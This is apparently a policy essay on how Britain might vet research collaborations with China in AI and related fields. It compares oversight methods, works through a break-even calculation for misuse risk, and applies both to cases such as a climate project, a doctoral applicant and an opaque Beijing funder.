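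A public list of barred institutions would give a lecturer an answer in minutes and treat British and Chinese researchers alike. But it would depend on accurate information, and the report also found that some Chinese academics' profiles no longer mentioned their defence work or affiliations. Publishing the list would give military researchers more reason to use a civilian university's address. The security services would therefore have to keep adding names, as MI5 did with CGTRI, the research funder it linked to Chinese intelligence.

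### What would a system-wide approach add?

In a September 2026 paper on protecting British science, Chatham House argues for "a more systemic approach to research security". The gaps between existing checks support this argument, because no office has to consider a laboratory's Chinese students, licences and co-authors together.

Other proposals describe bodies that could do this. The Council on Geostrategy's *China science and technology advancing geopolitical aims* (2025) calls for a scientific advisory board to judge whether particular collaborations and investments with China are appropriate. The board would work with an enlarged RCAT, the government team that advises universities on risky partners. A separate body would oversee protective measures across departments. Chatham House has endorsed a "China coordination centre", which would hold regular meetings between departments, gather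 expertise from business and universities, and pay for research based on public Chinese sources.

The scientific board is the most useful of these ideas for AI, because the government lacks people who can judge what a method would add to Chinese capabilities. But a board of eminent scientists that meets every two months would slow decisions. The board should write the rules and answer hard questions about technology, while full-time staff handle applications. A coordination centre would bring together information about individuals, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It would need to limit how long it kept their records and let them correct mistakes.

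### Could research security copy money-laundering rules?

Banks must look for signs of crime among their customers themselves, without waiting for the police to name suspects. They have to identify their customers, find out who really owns a company, check riskier customers more closely and report suspicious payments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards, and its members inspect one another. A country that performs badly may go on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary of it.

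QS Insights, a higher education magazine, proposes a system for research similar to the one against money laundering, with common international standards, checks that match the level of risk, mutual inspections and real consequences for weak protection. Countries built the anti-money-laundering system without a binding treaty, and more than two-thirds of OECD members already have some kind of research security policy, according to Southern Cross University in Australia. A book chapter, *A National Issue with Transnational Reach* (2026), adds that both systems protect something valuable but intangible from cross-border threats and impose rules on the institutions involved.

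Common standards would also make evasion harder. A hidden military funder refused by Britain could not simply turn to a Dutch or Canadian university with weaker checks. Banks have a duty to find a company's real owner, and universities need to make almost the same check when an unfamiliar Chinese institute offers them money.

The comparison with banks is weaker for ideas, because a payment has a sender, a recipient and an amount, while two scientists can talk for an hour and leave no record. Universities might also report too much, as banks do, because they fear punishment for reporting too little. If a research office reported every co-author with a Chinese name, it would bury the useful warnings and treat hundreds of people as suspects.

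In December 2025 Kathryn Westmore, who leads RUSI's work on financial crime, criticised a plan to extend money-laundering rules to universities and charities. According to RUSI's *Universities and private schools caught in anti-money laundering push* (2025), she said existing regulations should already keep out "dodgy money" and most of the new requirements would not be relevant. Her warning was about criminals' money, but it also applies to research security. Britain should borrow from these rules the search for the real owner and the mutual inspections, and leave out the rest of the paperwork.

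The methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Ease of evasion | Fairness to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, amber and green zones | Fast except in amber | High, if ministers update them | People can relabel red work | Good, if zones describe activities |
| Case by case | Slow | Low | Hard for declared projects, easy for informal ones | Considers the person, but often without giving reasons |
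| Selection by field | Fast | High | Easy to relabel | Excludes harmless work |
| System-wide oversight | Slow to build | Depends on the rules it applies | Harder, because someone compares the links | Needs limits on personal records |
| Ban on all joint AI work | Fast | High, once "AI" has a definition | Easy to relabel or hide | Poor |
| Money-laundering model | Slow to build, then fairly fast | High | Hard for payments, easy for unpaid work | Risks reports based on nationality |

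No method deals well with informal work between colleagues, because all of the methods depend on somebody knowing about it. They differ more in how they treat declared projects.

### A break-even calculation

Officials and universities still need a way to decide the cases that no rule settles. A simple calculation can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project with a Chinese university is worth £2 million to Britain, and that the harm to Britain would be £200 million if the Chinese military misused the results. Part of that harm would happen anyway, because the military has other sources. Britain's marginal contribution is the share that would not happen without the British work.

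If that share is 2%, misuse would cost Britain £4 million that it would otherwise have avoided. The project breaks even when the chance of misuse is 50%, because half of £4 million is £2 million. If the share is 20%, misuse would cost £40 million and the project breaks even at a 5% chance. In general:

break-even chance = value of the project ÷ (harm × British contribution)

| British contribution | Cost if misuse happens | Break-even chance of misuse |
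|---|---|---|
| 1% | £2 million | 100% |
| 2% | £4 million | 50% |
| 5% | £10 million | 20% |
| 20% | £40 million | 5% |

Officials may not need a precise estimate of the chance of misuse, which nobody can give. If the British contribution is 2%, an official should refuse only if misuse seems more likely than not, but at 20% a one in twenty chance is enough. The decision depends as much on the size of the contribution as on the partner's intentions. Yet universities spend most of their effort on investigating partners, and the government has few scientists who can estimate the contribution.

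The £2 million should include only what Britain would lose without the Chinese partner. If a group in Zurich could provide £1.5 million of the same benefit, the Chinese project is worth only £500,000 and, at a 20% contribution, breaks even at a 1.25% chance.

Conditions can also change the answer, as they should in an amber zone. Suppose a project has a 20% contribution and a 10% chance of misuse. The expected cost is £4 million, twice the benefit, so the university should refuse. If the British team withholds its unpublished control software, the project becomes less productive and its value falls to £1.7 million. But the contribution also falls to 4% and the expected cost to £800,000, so the university should accept.

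Delay can make a worthwhile project no longer worth doing. Suppose the contribution is 20% and the chance of misuse is 3%, for an expected cost of £1.2 million. The original project is worth more than that. But if officials take six months to decide and the industrial sponsor reduces its support, the project's value might fall to £800,000, which is less than the expected cost even though the risk hasn't changed.

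### What does the sum leave out?

A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a project's entire value. A one in 10,000 chance of causing £100 billion of damage has an expected cost of £10 million, five times the value of the project. At one in a million, the expected cost is only £100,000. A university could not tell those two chances apart with the evidence available to it. For work that might help someone make a biological weapon or strip the safeguards from a powerful model, it is safer to set a fixed limit than to rely on an estimate.

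Small leaks can also add up to more harm than anyone expected. Suppose a weapons maker needs five pieces of know-how to build a drone swarm, and five British universities each have one. Each university can truthfully say that its piece is useless without the other four, so it counts its own contribution to the risk as close to zero and approves its project. Together the five projects are worth £10 million, but they also create a 10% chance of a £200 million harm, which is an expected cost of £20 million. Only someone who sees all five projects can make this comparison, which is the best argument for system-wide oversight.

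Some benefits are missing as well. If regular contact between British and Chinese specialists lowered the chance of a £1 billion crisis by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth £1 million, half as much as the project itself. But supporters could make this argument for almost any project. Officials should therefore count this benefit only when the contact is new and the people involved could help in an emergency, which two graduate students sharing a dataset probably couldn't.

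The person weighing the benefits of research against its harms may not suffer those harms. A university receives most of the benefit of research whose harm falls on the whole country, so a university that cared only about its budget would approve too much. An official may be blamed for a leak but seldom for research that never happened, so the official has reason to refuse or wait. The university and the official should each write down their estimates and reasons, so that a third person can see where they disagree.

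An academic who wants a project approved can also write "1%" in the box and get the answer they want. A guest commentary for RUSI warned that research security would become "a box-ticking exercise" unless academics changed their culture. The calculation is useful only if someone who knows the technology questions the numbers.

### A climate-modelling project

Suppose a British university wants to build an AI model of floods and heatwaves with a civilian university in China. Climate is one of the Joint Commission's four fields. Scientists from both countries also studied climate risks together from 2013 to 2021, with support from the Foreign Office and China's environment ministry, according to Chatham House's *The UK–China Cooperation on Climate Change Risk Assessment programme*.

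Armed forces use weather forecasts too, so some military use is possible. But China has plenty of its own forecasters, and anyone can download good AI weather models. If the British contribution were 0.5%, the expected harm would be only half of the project's £2 million value, even if misuse were certain.

The government could settle this case with a rule that approves climate research in advance if the partner is not on the list of barred institutions and the team uses no restricted data. The condition about partners is essential, because the Chinese weapons maker that signed a deal with Imperial College London in 2019 also proposed to work on ocean forecasting. The university should have to seek approval again if the partner changes, or if the project moves from forecasting floods to tracking people displaced by them.

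### A doctoral applicant in drone coordination

A talented Chinese graduate applies for a doctorate on how groups of drones can search a disaster area. She has no known military links. The laboratory has an open project that uses simulations and published methods, and another that uses unpublished software from a defence company.

Suppose her four years of research would be worth £500,000 to Britain, and that the possible harm is again £200 million. If she joins the open project, her later work in China might contribute 1% of that harm, so admitting her breaks even at a 25% chance that she ends up helping the military. If she joins the defence company's project, she might contribute 5%, and the break-even chance falls to 5%. Officials can reduce the risk much more reliably by deciding which project she joins than by studying her character, which could take months and still not tell them where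 she will work in ten years.

The laboratory should offer the student the open project and keep the defence company's files where she can't reach them. A ban on Chinese students in robotics would be quicker and more predictable than judging her case individually, but it would punish her for what other people might do, and Britain would lose her research. If she had trained at a military university, or her scholarship obliged her to work for a weapons maker, the Foreign Office would have good reason to refuse her even the open project.

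She also deserves a prompt answer. The government could promise a decision within 30 working days, the time it allows for an initial review of a takeover. If officials missed the deadline, a senior official would have to decide or explain the delay. The application would not be approved automatically, because that would favour applicants whose histories were hard to check, or refused automatically, because applicants would then suffer for the government's shortage of experts. The Foreign Office should tell applicants it refuses as much of the reason as it safely can, and let them correct factual mistakes, such as being confused with someone of the same name.

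The government isn't planning changes of this kind in response to the CGTRI alert. Alicia Kearns, a Conservative MP, asked in October 2026 whether the alert would lead to reforms of ATAS, the scheme that vets such applicants. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, said there were "no current plans" for this, although officials keep the scheme under review, according to UK Parliament's *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026). This answer is reasonable for CGTRI, since the alert concerned a funder and ATAS vets people, but it doesn't address the delays.

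### A shared incident-reporting standard

British and Chinese officials want to agree on what counts as an AI accident and what a report of one should contain. This is among the safest kinds of cooperation on AI. The benefit is hard to express in pounds because it comes from avoiding a crisis, but even a small benefit would justify the work, since it would add almost nothing to China's capabilities.

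A rule should cover the form and the definitions. Ministers could give diplomats and AISI, the institute that tests AI models, standing permission to negotiate both. Completed reports need judgement because they may describe unfixed flaws.

Ministers should make that judgement before an emergency, deciding which facts the duty officer may share without asking and who can approve sharing more at any hour. If an AI agent were spreading through a hospital's computers, officials could not wait for every Whitehall department to agree on a message to Beijing.

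### Funding from an opaque institute

An institute in Beijing offers a British professor £2 million for research on detecting hidden messages. Its website gives an address and a list of friendly-sounding aims, but not the name of its owner.

The break-even sum is of little use here because the professor can't estimate the chance of misuse without knowing who would use the results, and an intelligence service hiding behind an institute would try to make that chance look small. A firm rule works better. The university should refuse the money until the institute provides evidence of where it comes from. Britain might occasionally lose an honest but secretive funder this way, but money is usually easier to replace than a rare skill or a group of patients.

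The rule should also apply when the money stays in China and pays only for the co-author's half of a project. The professor may have to rely on what his co-author tells him. If he asks, records the answer and has no reason to doubt it, he has acted reasonably. If the answer later proves false, the university should treat him as a possible victim, because academics who expect punishment for an honest mistake are less likely to report one.

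Elmore said universities "remain responsible for due diligence" on their collaborations, with advice from RCAT. That makes sense for checks a university can do, such as reading a contract or looking up a company's owner. But MI5 said CGTRI had obscured its links to the Ministry of State Security, so even a careful research office might not have found them. The state has to provide information about hidden links like these.

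Universities could also share the vetting they can do themselves. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, puts universities' spending on vetting partners at close to £11 million a year and rising. ARMA, which represents research managers, and Jisc, which provides universities' digital services, have worked on a shared Research Collaboration Diligence Exchange. If one university had already traced the Beijing institute's owner, another could use the result instead of paying for the same search. The exchange would have to let institutes challenge errors, since one mistaken entry could shut an institute out of every British university.

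### Where do the aims really conflict?

The aims hardly conflict in three of the four cases. Britain can study floods with China, agree on a reporting form and refuse anonymous money, each with little harm to the other aims. The aims do conflict over the doctoral applicant. Keeping her out of the open project would reduce the risk that her skills later help the Chinese military, but Britain would lose a good researcher over a danger that may never arise. Better vetting can ease this conflict but not remove it.

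The aims also conflict over joint testing of AI models, because the methods that would teach both sides the most are the ones Britain has most reason to keep secret. If testers share only their scores, each side has to trust results it can't fully check. There is no formula for deciding how much usefulness a test can lose before it is not worth doing.

A minister should make such choices openly and answer for them in Parliament. Bryant told MPs that the government probably needed to be "a bit more upfront" about trade-offs. Ministers could publish their reasons without revealing intelligence. They could say, for example, that they had refused a joint test because it would have exposed ways around a model's safeguards, but would consider one limited to published questions. A laboratory could learn something from that explanation, which Ming Yang could not do when it was refused.

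Beijing has suggested that public warnings about Chinese spying damage cooperation on AI safety, a possible third conflict, but Britain would be unwise to soften them in return for talks. Chinese officials would learn that threatening to walk away works, and universities would lose the information they need to refuse a hidden funder. The evidence so far suggests that Beijing can tolerate the warnings. Ma and Zhang report that on 8 October 2026, eight days after MI5 named CGTRI, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng urged closer economic and financial cooperation in a video call with the chancellor, John Healey. This supports Parton's view that firmness on security need not end the relationship, though one call about the economy does not prove that talks on AI would survive a worse dispute.
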